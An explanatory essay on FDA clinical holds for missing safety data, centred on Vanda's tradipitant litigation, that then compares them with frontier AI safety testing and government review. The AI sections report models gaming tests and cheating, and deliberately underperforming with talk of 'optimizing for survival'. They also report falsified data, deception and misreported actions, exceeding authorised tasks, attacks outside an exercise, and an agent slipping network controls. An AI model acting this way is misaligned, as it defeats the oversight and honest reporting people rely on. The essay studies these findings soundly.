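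A challenge to the insufficient-information ground would probably lose, because the statute allows holds for reasons established by regulation, and a court can read that clause to cover this ground without deferring to FDA. Under *Loper Bright*, a court still asks whether Congress gave the agency discretion and, if so, whether the agency reasoned properly within its limits. Judge Bates's ruling mostly concerned the agency's reasoning, specifically how FDA had weighed scientific evidence, which *Loper Bright* left to the APA's deferential test.

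The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied the new approach to Vanda six months later. In 2021 the company had asked FDA to put tradipitant on its fast track, which gives promising drugs for serious conditions more help and quicker review. FDA refused, largely because the hold prevented Vanda from running the long-term studies that could show the drug met a long-term need. FDA's internal checklist ruled out fast-track requests whose supporting trials were on hold. Writing for a unanimous panel, Edwards (2024) cited *Loper Bright* and upheld the refusal in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*. On 17 November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Review of FDA Denial of Vanda Stomach Drug*, 2025).

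Vanda challenged the hold again in that appeal, arguing that the 2022 law on non-animal methods had made the hold unreasonable. Edwards did not decide the point because Vanda had not raised it in the lower court. He also held that Vanda could no longer bring challenges to the hold that it could have made in the first lawsuit, and he invited the company to take its new argument to FDA.

Vanda also pointed out that FDA had let eight patients take tradipitant outside trials under its expanded-access programme, some for more than a year. Edwards answered that the programme has a different legal standard. Eight people are also too few to show much about safety. If the drug seriously harmed one long-term user in 20, there would be a 66 percent chance that none of the eight was harmed, even if all had taken it long enough for the harm to appear.

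Vanda did win a case against FDA in August 2025, over Hetlioz, a sleep drug it wanted to sell for jet lag. The D.C. Circuit found that FDA had acted arbitrarily by rejecting the application without giving Vanda a hearing (Bloomberg Law, *Vanda's Jet Lag Drug Gets Fresh FDA Look After Court Ruling*, 2025). FDA had questioned the reliability of the studies behind Vanda's expert evidence. According to Arnold & Porter's *Lessons from Vanda v. FDA* (2025), the court thought this only showed that there was a genuine dispute for a hearing to resolve. The ruling limits FDA's ability to settle scientific disputes by declaring that none exists. It does not carry over easily to holds, because it concerned the right to a hearing on a marketing application, and FDA can impose a hold without a hearing.

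### The dispute since the ruling

Bates issued another opinion in the original case on 6 May 2021, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Admin* (2021), in which he called the hold the "underlying dispute". FDA Law Blog's *Vanda Lay Litigation Industries Inc* (2024), a list of the company's lawsuits, lists the case as concerning the unsealing of records. The hold on long-term gastroparesis trials stayed in place, and Vanda had still not run the dog study by the time of the 2024 appeal.

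Vanda had more success with a separate partial hold, which FDA had placed on long-term studies of tradipitant for motion sickness. Vanda had sued over that hold. In October 2025, after the Hetlioz ruling, the company and FDA agreed on a framework to settle or pause several of their disputes. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), Vanda would drop the suit and FDA would review the hold again.

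FDA lifted the partial hold in December 2025. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* explains that the agency had come to agree with Vanda that motion sickness is an acute response that ends on its own, not a chronic or recurring condition. A drug taken for a single journey did not need another six-month dog study. Vanda's existing data became sufficient because FDA changed its view of how people would use the drug, not because of new animal data. FDA has since approved tradipitant to prevent vomiting caused by motion, and Vanda sells it as Nereus.

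The same reasoning does not apply to gastroparesis, which is chronic. FDA declined to approve tradipitant for it in 2024 and denied Vanda a hearing on that application in March 2026. Sutter (2026) reported in *US FDA Denies Tradipitant Hearing, Says Not Enough Efficacy, Safety Data* that the agency found the data could not support this use. Kim (2026) reported in *Vanda's NDA Rejection Challenge Can't Be Heard At DC Court* that Vanda's separate challenge to the rejection stalled in July 2026, when a district judge said he no longer had jurisdiction because the company had taken the same argument to the D.C. Circuit.

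On 27 April 2026, Vanda sued again over the gastroparesis hold. Vanda alleges that FDA unlawfully issued a partial hold that prevents it from studying Nereus's long-term safety in these patients, and it disputes both of FDA's reasons, as Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026) reported. The suit appears undecided as of early October 2026.

Vanda must first persuade the court that its 2020 loss does not bar the claim, which may depend on whether FDA issued a new order or kept the old one. If it succeeds, it can raise arguments that Bates never considered, including the 2022 law and FDA's approval of the drug for short-term use. The approval is weak support for a year of daily dosing, though, because people take motion sickness drugs only occasionally.

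## Why missing data alone might justify stopping a trial, and when it does not

Judge Bates had to decide only whether the law let FDA stop Vanda's trial over a missing study. Whether a regulator should have that power is a harder question, because a hold for missing data can delay a drug that would have harmed nobody.

### Why the sponsor has to fill the gap

Before a drug's first trial, the sponsor holds nearly all the evidence about it. The sponsor made the compound and chose and paid for the animal studies. If the file has no dog study, FDA cannot run one during its 30-day review, and outside scientists usually have no supply of the drug to test. The sponsor can commission the study, so it makes sense to put the burden of providing it on the sponsor.

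The insufficient-information ground also gives sponsors a reason to run necessary safety studies. If FDA could stop a trial only by proving that the drug was dangerous, sponsors would have a regulatory incentive to avoid such studies. A dog study that found no problems would gain the sponsor nothing with FDA, because the trial could go ahead without it, while a bad result could stop the trial. Under the insufficient-information ground, a sponsor that skips a necessary study can expect a hold, and running the study gives it a chance to proceed.

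American law on industrial chemicals comes close to requiring proof of danger. Undark (2020) reported that manufacturers have no legal obligation to test their own chemicals, that the burden falls mainly on the Environmental Protection Agency, and that more than 40,000 largely unanalysed chemicals were on sale. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (1997) argued that lawsuits also discourage testing. People who sue over a slow-acting chemical must produce research showing that it caused their illness, and a company that tests its chemicals may supply that evidence. She concluded that manufacturers rationally choose ignorance, and reported that no toxicity research existed for over 80 percent of chemicals in commerce. The legal scholar Lin also calls the failure to test a rational response to markets, liability rules and regulation.

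The comparison between chemicals and drugs is imperfect. A chemical may take decades to cause cancer, and the patient may never trace the illness to the chemical's maker. A drug that injures volunteers in Phase 1 can end the project within days, so sponsors have their own reasons to test for immediate harm. Sponsors have less reason to look for harm that appears late or resembles ordinary illness.

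The painkiller Vioxx is an example. According to *Dangerous Times* (Kapczynski, 2018), scientists at its maker, Merck, raised concerns early on about its effects on the heart, but Merck designed none of its approval studies to evaluate that risk. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after five years on the market. By then nearly 30,000 people had brought claims over cardiac events. The FDA had reviewed Vioxx, so the power to demand data protects people only if reviewers ask for the right data.

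Kapczynski was partly answering Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who would end FDA's power to ban drugs and have it compete with private certifiers. Epstein reasons that many organisations could evaluate existing evidence. Kapczynski argues that FDA's core function is to get companies to produce evidence and then to validate it, because companies seeking profit have little reason to look for problems with their own products. She was writing about approval for sale, but her argument applies at least as well to a first trial, when a certifier would have no human evidence to evaluate.

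The last argument concerns who bears the risk. Healthy volunteers receive payment but no medical benefit, and they cannot weigh a danger that nobody has measured. They can consent to the uncertainty, but it is hard to justify asking them to when the sponsor could have removed it with an ordinary study. This argument is weaker for patients because they may benefit from the treatment. Early trials of the cancer cell therapies Kymriah and Carvykti, for example, showed strong signs of benefit.

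### What the power costs

A reviewer can call any file incomplete, because a safety study can always be longer, larger or done in another species. The "sufficient information" standard does not define how much data is enough. Participants in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's industry-funded roundtable said that FDA rarely tells sponsors to provide less data.

Karim Mikhail, then acting director of CBER, wrote in FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that sponsors submit too much data partly because they fear holds. The number of holds therefore understates the burden created by FDA's power to impose them. CDER held about 9 percent of new INDs in fiscal 2013, but some of the rest probably included studies that sponsors ran only to avoid a hold.

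Nobody has measured that hidden cost well. One estimate comes from *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that interviewed biotechnology executives and investors. According to the paper, a sponsor needs roughly 18 to 24 months to start a Phase 1 trial in the United States and could start 6 to 12 months sooner in Australia, where the sponsor notifies the regulator and an ethics committee reviews the science. A typical small company spends about $2 million a month and has about two years of cash, so the extra wait would use up between a quarter and half of its money.

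Only part of that wait is related to holds. IFP attributes most of the gap to manufacturing work before the IND, some of which FDA does not formally require, and about six months of the American timeline to ethics review and hospital contracts after FDA has cleared the trial. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA division director, also told BioSpace that the major delays are at trial sites (*Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA's Trialblazer rolls out*). Removing the insufficient-information ground would not speed up hospital contracts.

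IFP adds that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of worse safety. But a real difference could have gone unnoticed, because serious injuries in early trials are rare and the Reagan-Udall Foundation's figures imply that most of the Australian trials were not early-stage. Australian ethics committees also examine the animal data, so the comparison supports a lighter review but cannot show what would happen if nobody could require that data.

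Critics also argue that FDA has lopsided incentives, because reporters can name a volunteer injured by a drug but nobody can identify the patients who died because a drug came late. Some historical evidence supports this. Kapczynski notes that Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide, became a legend. Few reviewers, if any, seem to have become famous for approving a drug quickly. Kapczynski also notes that major extensions of drug regulation have typically followed publicised tragedies.

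But FDA also faces political pressure to be less cautious. Congress urged it to approve drugs on less evidence in 2016 and passed a law in 2018 that eased access to unapproved drugs, and the current administration has made faster trials a priority. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter offers a piercing analysis of the FDA*, the Harvard political scientist called it a myth that the agency is power hungry and said officials usually want authority when they think they can use it for public health. That does not fully answer the critics, since officials who don't seek power may still fear blame. Carpenter's own history of FDA stresses the importance of an agency's reputation, according to a review, Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*.

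FDA does not always err towards caution. One roundtable participant described a children's trial in which FDA required a higher starting dose than the sponsor had proposed. The second and third groups of children developed reversible toxicity, and FDA then held the programme for nearly a year.

### When a missing test is worth the delay

Both sides are weighing the injuries a test would prevent against the cost of waiting for it. A hold for a missing test is worthwhile when

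p × d × N × h × w > C

- p is the chance that the drug has a serious toxicity that the existing data have not revealed.
- d is the chance that the test would detect it.
- N is the number of participants who will take the drug.
- h is the share of them the toxicity would harm.
- w is the weight given to preventing one injury.
- C is the cost of the delay, in the same units as w.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drug has a 3 percent chance of being toxic, that the missing test would detect the toxicity 60 percent of the time, and that the toxicity would injure 25 percent of participants. The chance that the drug is toxic and the test detects it is 1.8 percent. In a trial of 24 volunteers, the toxicity would injure six, so the test would prevent 0.018 × 6, or about 0.11 injuries on average. In a trial of 3,000 patients, the toxicity would injure 750, so the test would prevent 13.5 injuries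 on average.

If the test takes three months and the sponsor loses $2 million a month, C is $6 million. The hold on the small trial is then worthwhile only if preventing one injury is worth more than about $56 million. For the large trial, the threshold is about $440,000. A company running the large trial would probably lose more each month, but not 125 times more.

The answer for the small trial depends heavily on how much FDA already knows. If the sponsor has tested the drug in only one species, p might be 20 percent and h 50 percent. The test would prevent 1.44 injuries on average among the 24 volunteers, and the break-even weight would fall to about $4 million. Dosing volunteers one at a time reduces the value of the test if the harm would appear within hours, because doctors might stop after four volunteers, but it does little against an injury that takes weeks to appear.

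The formula also assumes that the test never gives a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one harmless drug in ten, 9.7 percent of all tests would be false alarms and 1.8 percent would catch a real danger. Each false alarm could mean another delay or the loss of a good drug. The dispute over whether dogs predict human harm therefore matters for both kinds of error, because a poor test misses real dangers and flags harmless drugs.

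Delay may also harm patients' health. Suppose that all 3,000 patients would take the drug, that 4 percent of them will die during the three-month delay, and that the drug has an even chance of working and would halve those deaths if it did. The delay would then lead to 3,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 30, additional deaths on average while preventing 13.5 injuries, so stopping the trial is no longer justified. With these values of p, d and h, the delay does more harm than good whenever it would cause more than 0.45 percent of patients, about one in 220, to lose something as serious as the injury.

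The number of participants does not affect that comparison, because a larger trial increases the injuries and the lost benefits in the same proportion. It would matter if the cost of delay were a fixed sum of money. When delay harms the patients in the trial, the comparison depends on how sick they are and how likely the drug is to help them. Few migraine patients would lose anything comparable to a serious injury by waiting three months for a drug, so the hold is justified.

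The effect on future patients is the hardest part of the calculation. IFP notes that about 90 percent of new medicines fail before they reach the market, so this example assumes a drug has a 10 percent chance of approval. If the drug would save 100 lives a year and a three-month hold on its first trial delays approval by three months, the delay leads to 100 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 2.5, deaths on average, compared with 0.11 injuries among the volunteers. Even if an injury counts as much as a death, the hold fails the test for any drug that would save more than about four lives a year.

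Some of that loss may never occur, because a sponsor can often do other work during a hold. Still, on these numbers, anyone who counts future patients equally with volunteers should want far fewer holds on first trials than FDA orders. FDA's regulation concerns only the risks to people in the trial, on the principle that researchers should not expose volunteers to a danger they could have measured, even to benefit others. Much of the case for holding Phase 1 trials over insufficient information depends on that principle, and a reader who rejects it will find that the numbers alone only weakly support such holds.

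### Four limits, and how well FDA keeps to them

The formula also implies that FDA's demands should be specific. A reviewer who cannot name the harm a test might reveal has no basis for estimating p or d, and the sponsor cannot tell when it has done enough. FDA is more specific after a hold, when its letter must list the deficiencies, than before one. Even so, the roundtable asked for a written rationale and a path to resolution on every hold. Before filing, sponsors often have to guess what FDA requires. Mikhail told an industry convention that FDA's IND guidance "doesn't really specify what is necessary" for Phase 1.

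For missing data to justify a hold, the sponsor must also be able to obtain it. Wagner separates preventable uncertainty, which more testing would resolve, from questions that no feasible experiment can answer. She quotes the legal scholar Thomas McGarity's example that showing with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take three million exposed animals and three million controls. A hold that lasted until someone ran such a study would amount to a ban. Sponsors can meet most of FDA's demands with ordinary work, such as supplying a missing certificate of analysis or running a dog study of standard length. An exception is a gap in a supplier's confidential file, which the sponsor cannot fill itself.

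A test is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change whether or how the trial proceeds. If the trial would go ahead on the same terms whatever an animal study showed, waiting for the study would prevent no injuries. FDA accepted a version of this reasoning in 1987, when it agreed that a gap in the investigator brochure might be too minor to justify a hold and that it would have to find that the gap was material before imposing one.

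FDA's manufacturing requirements are harder to defend on this point. If a sponsor wants to compare its drug with one that European or Japanese regulators have approved but FDA has not, FDA treats the comparator as investigational and expects a full new description of its chemistry and manufacture. The Reagan-Udall Foundation puts the average cost at $3.1 million and the highest at $20 million. FDA needs to know that the batch is genuine, but nothing else in that work seems likely to lead it to stop the trial.

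Finally, the data FDA demands should be proportionate to the exposure. FDA's written standards largely do this, since the recommended animal studies lengthen with the trial and a 100-microgram study needs very little animal data. FDA also let patients take tradipitant for 12 weeks but not for a year. Finrow (2026), in *You Can Just (Not) Do Stuff*, objects that in practice FDA applies full IND requirements to microdose studies and pivotal trials alike. This is overstated for animal data, although the sponsor of a microdose study must still file an IND and wait 30 days. A case described at the roundtable supports his complaint. A single observation in one animal led to a cap on the human dose at a tenth of the NOAEL, which the relevant guidance did not require.

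FDA adjusts less consistently for how sick the participants are. It accepts smaller testing programmes for some cancer drugs, and the roundtable wanted the same flexibility for any severe or life-threatening disease. The roundtable's illustrative grid allows a streamlined safety review when patients have an untreatable fatal disease, even if the drug belongs to a class known for severe side effects. The formula does not support going that far. If p and h are both 50 percent and d is 60 percent, the test spares 15 percent of patients a serious injury, far more than the 1 percent who died waiting in the earlier example.

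FDA could also make delays less harmful while keeping the protection a hold provides. The roundtable proposed using the term "notice of additional information required" instead of "clinical hold" for requests for data made before anyone has taken the drug. The trial would still stop, but the sponsor's reputation might suffer less. That benefit might fade once investors learned what the new term meant.

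Earlier review is more promising because a sponsor that learns of a gap before filing can run the missing study while finishing the rest of the application. On 15 September 2026, FDA (2026) announced the final design of its pilot for reviewing INDs in parts, which it hopes will reduce the risk of a hold. FDA keeps its full power to impose one, according to National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*.

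## How complete the safety evidence on a new AI model is

A government that wanted to delay an AI model for missing safety data, as FDA can delay a drug trial, would need to know what data the developer could reasonably have produced. The largest developers already test each frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable available) and publish the results in a system card. They are often frank there about the weaknesses of the tests.

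### What developers test, and who checks

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tests its models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research. Its own policy for these models, the Preparedness Framework, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards.

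OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a typical set of tests for a model that writes software. In biology, OpenAI asked the model written questions, such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that had gone wrong, and compared its answers with those of scientists. The model beat the median expert on virology questions, as did every other model in the comparison, but fell short of the median scientist on questions about errors in common published procedures. These tests can only suggest whether the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is what OpenAI's High threshold concerns.

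The cyber tests are more direct, because the model has to break into software or move through an imitation network. OpenAI measured the model's skill at AI research by having it reproduce changes to the company's own code and diagnose 20 past problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. Testers also examine a model's conduct, such as whether it stays within its instructions and reports honestly on what it did.

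Outside organisations do some of this work. Irregular, a security company, runs cyber tests, and Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber ability and conduct. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much work a model can do unaided. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

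METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A drug sponsor has to give FDA the full data from the main toxicology studies, whereas METR saw what OpenAI agreed to share.

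### A measurement with no usable value

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
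| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tooling. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The scoring rule therefore changes the result by a factor of more than 20. At 11.3 hours, the model would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the disputed attempts doesn't help, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

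METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That judgment was reasonable, but some of the evidence came from the company being evaluated, and a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump. METR's method had worked on earlier models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

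### Tests that are too easy

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran it on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100 percent. A perfect score has the same defect as an animal study in which no dose caused harm, because it doesn't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test.

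OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data. It built a replacement test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The new test answered the immediate question, but 20 flaws is a small sample, and now that they are public, they can enter the next model's training data.

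Tests in other areas also become too easy to be useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or web page is meant to redirect the model, because recent models scored at or near the maximum on them.

### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests show how a model will behave in use only if it behaves the same way during the test, and that has become harder to assume. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by taking 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and having each model carry out the final step in a simulation. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misconduct and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic.

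OpenAI then excluded the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that stated suspicion does not explain the improvement. It doesn't rule out suspicion that the model never wrote down, and the chain of thought has become a less reliable guide. OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) long, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent.

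Apollo Research found more awareness in its own tests of Astra, in 41.1 percent of samples overall and 50.6 percent at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo rarely saw the misconduct it was looking for. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning how far it acts as its developers intend.

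Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. In some runs the model attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise, for instance by inventing fake identities to get malicious code accepted. AISI found this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports later AISI figures, in which Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent.

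Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, AISI's results are much weaker evidence about real networks. But AISI noted that other developers' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their limits. AISI was running further experiments when OpenAI published the card.

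### Ability that a test fails to bring out

A low score can reflect how testers ran the test. On one set of biology questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking seemed to do worse than other models because it refused 30 percent of the questions or gave deliberately limited answers. A user who found a way around the refusals might still get the information. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

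Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex show how differences in tooling can make models hard to compare. The model often stopped early to ask for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and Irregular had to restart it. It solved 86 percent of the simulated network attacks, while the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking solved all of them. But Irregular ran the newer model in OpenAI's software and GPT-5.2 Thinking in a system Irregular had built, so the scores do not show how much of the difference came from the models.

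OpenAI partly allows for this in its network tests by running each scenario 16 times and counting a single success as a pass. A model that completes an attack only one time in 20 would still pass 56 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), so the rule often detects unreliable abilities.

Repeated runs help less if a model underperforms on purpose. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on science questions, and in some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. OpenAI reports that Astra can also do this undetected when told to, even if a monitor is looking specifically for it. That test shows only that Astra is able to do this, but it makes a low score from such a model weaker evidence than it used to be.

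### Too little time, or the wrong version

Apollo had access to Astra for three days, and only two of those days included high-volume access with the chain of thought. Apollo was cautious about its own results partly because the time was short.

In April 2026, AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5 before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's cyber safeguards and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That conclusion gives the company's own tests too little weight, but a seller's tests of its own repair are weak grounds for trust. Drug reviewers face the same problem when a sponsor changes its manufacturing process after the animal studies.

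Testers cannot settle some questions with ordinary pre-release access. METR found it mildly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, testers would have to ask whether training had improved its conduct or taught it to avoid detection. METR considers this impossible to check without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

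### How developers act on missing evidence

Developers have already had to decide what to do when their tests cannot show that a model is safe enough. The usual result is a "cannot rule out" finding, which means the tests did not establish whether the model is above or below a capability threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. The measures in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) aim to make it harder to misuse the model for catastrophic harm or to steal it. The company reserved the right to relax them if further testing cleared the model. Anthropic later explained that, because of better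 test scores, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

Like the insufficient-information ground, the policy does not require a finding of danger. But the consequence was milder than a clinical hold, because Anthropic released the model with extra safeguards.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month later, it did the same with GPT-5's reasoning model.

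The reasoning is clearest for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Earlier models had missed the mark on at least one of OpenAI's three cyber tests, which helped the company conclude they were below the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI did not take this as proof of High ability, because the tests leave out much of what a real attack involves, such as defenders who notice and respond. Passing them therefore cannot establish that a model is dangerous, although missing the mark on one can help to clear it. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in a harder Irregular test of multi-stage attacks, which was evidence against High ability. OpenAI released it with monitoring and identity checks for people who often used its riskier cyber functions.

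GPT-6 Astra is the only one of these cases in which a "cannot rule out" finding stopped work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

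Eleven days later, a significant number of those tasks were still on pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning, or training that rewards a model for good results, for its latest models. That pause was at least partly a response to actual harm, because agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it ran smaller experiments to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Of these decisions, this one is the closest to a clinical hold for missing data, although OpenAI imposed it on itself and decided when to lift it.

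OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that further testing had filled the gap in the evidence and shown Astra to be at the Critical level. On 3 September it released the model with restricted access to its strongest cyber functions. OpenAI went ahead because it judged its new safeguards sufficient, a decision its own framework leaves to the company.

### A release that bad results stopped

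Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use external tools when this was unsafe.

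OpenAI had the evidence it needed in this case, and the evidence was unfavourable, so its decision resembles an FDA hold for unreasonable risk rather than one for insufficient information. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off, because the new model was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company plans to investigate the cause of the regression, which more testing might help it find.

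OpenAI also stopped a training run in September after an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot through a gap in its network controls. According to Mint, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models in response to the incident.

### What more testing could settle

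Extra time and access would easily close some of these gaps. Apollo could have run more tests in three weeks than in three days, and AISI needed only a chance to examine GPT-5.5's final safeguards. AISI's 2 attacks in 500 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 0.05 to 1.4 percent. Several thousand more runs would narrow that range considerably, but they would not show whether Astra would make such attacks on a real network.

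Tests of cyber ability are the easiest to improve, because an attack either works or it doesn't. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding on Astra, using a new benchmark and experts who tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system. In biology, a direct test would compare novices doing harmless laboratory work with and without the model's help. The method is straightforward, but the trial would probably take months, and the developer might replace the model soon afterwards.

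Rerunning METR's tasks would mostly reproduce the disagreement over cheating. METR could repair the bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, but testers would still lack a common rule for scoring a model that finds a new one. METR's standard method counts an attempt that exploits a bug as a failure. When GPT-5.3-Codex got around two of OpenAI's network tests by finding secrets in a logging system, OpenAI patched the hole but described the behaviour as "realistic but unintended tradecraft" and cited it as a sign of ability. Both choices are sensible, since METR wants to know whether the model can do the assigned work and OpenAI wants to know whether it can break into systems.

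Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is even harder to assess. OpenAI prefers to judge its simulations by asking another model to pick the real record out of a pair. That model chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell the two apart. This measures how realistic the finished record looks to the judge, not whether Astra recognised the simulation while working in it. Apollo reads the model's chain of thought, so its method depends on what the model writes down. No tester in these cases could show that a model's conduct in a test would carry over to real use.

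AI developers also have no shared standard for how much evidence is enough. A drug sponsor can plan for M3(R2)'s nine-month study even if it disputes the figure. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" without defining "many" or "hardened". Anthropic's policy required a model to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold, and Anthropic decided what was sufficient.

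A developer could often meet a demand for more evidence about a model's cyber ability within weeks. If the demand were about whether the model will stay within its instructions after release, the developer could run more tests but would have no accepted way to show that they were enough. A delay that depended on that answer could last until researchers agreed on a method.

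## Whether any government can delay an AI model for lack of evidence

As of early December 2026, neither US federal law nor the European Union's AI Act expressly authorized stopping an AI model's release because safety evidence was missing. The US government delayed models from two developers in June 2026, but it cited a risk in one case and made a request in the other. The EU can demand missing information, fine a company that withholds it and examine the model itself, which brings it closer to FDA's rule.

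### A review that developers can decline

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was considering an executive order on new AI models. He wanted models that might create security vulnerabilities to reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*.

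His comparison fits FDA's approval of a drug for sale, for which the sponsor has to show that the drug is safe and effective. Before a first trial, the sponsor only has to give FDA enough information to assess the risks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, was already testing models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had done 40 evaluations. One think tank put its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at $30 million. Those resources would limit in practice any power to stop a release for missing data, because someone has to read the developer's evidence and identify what is missing.

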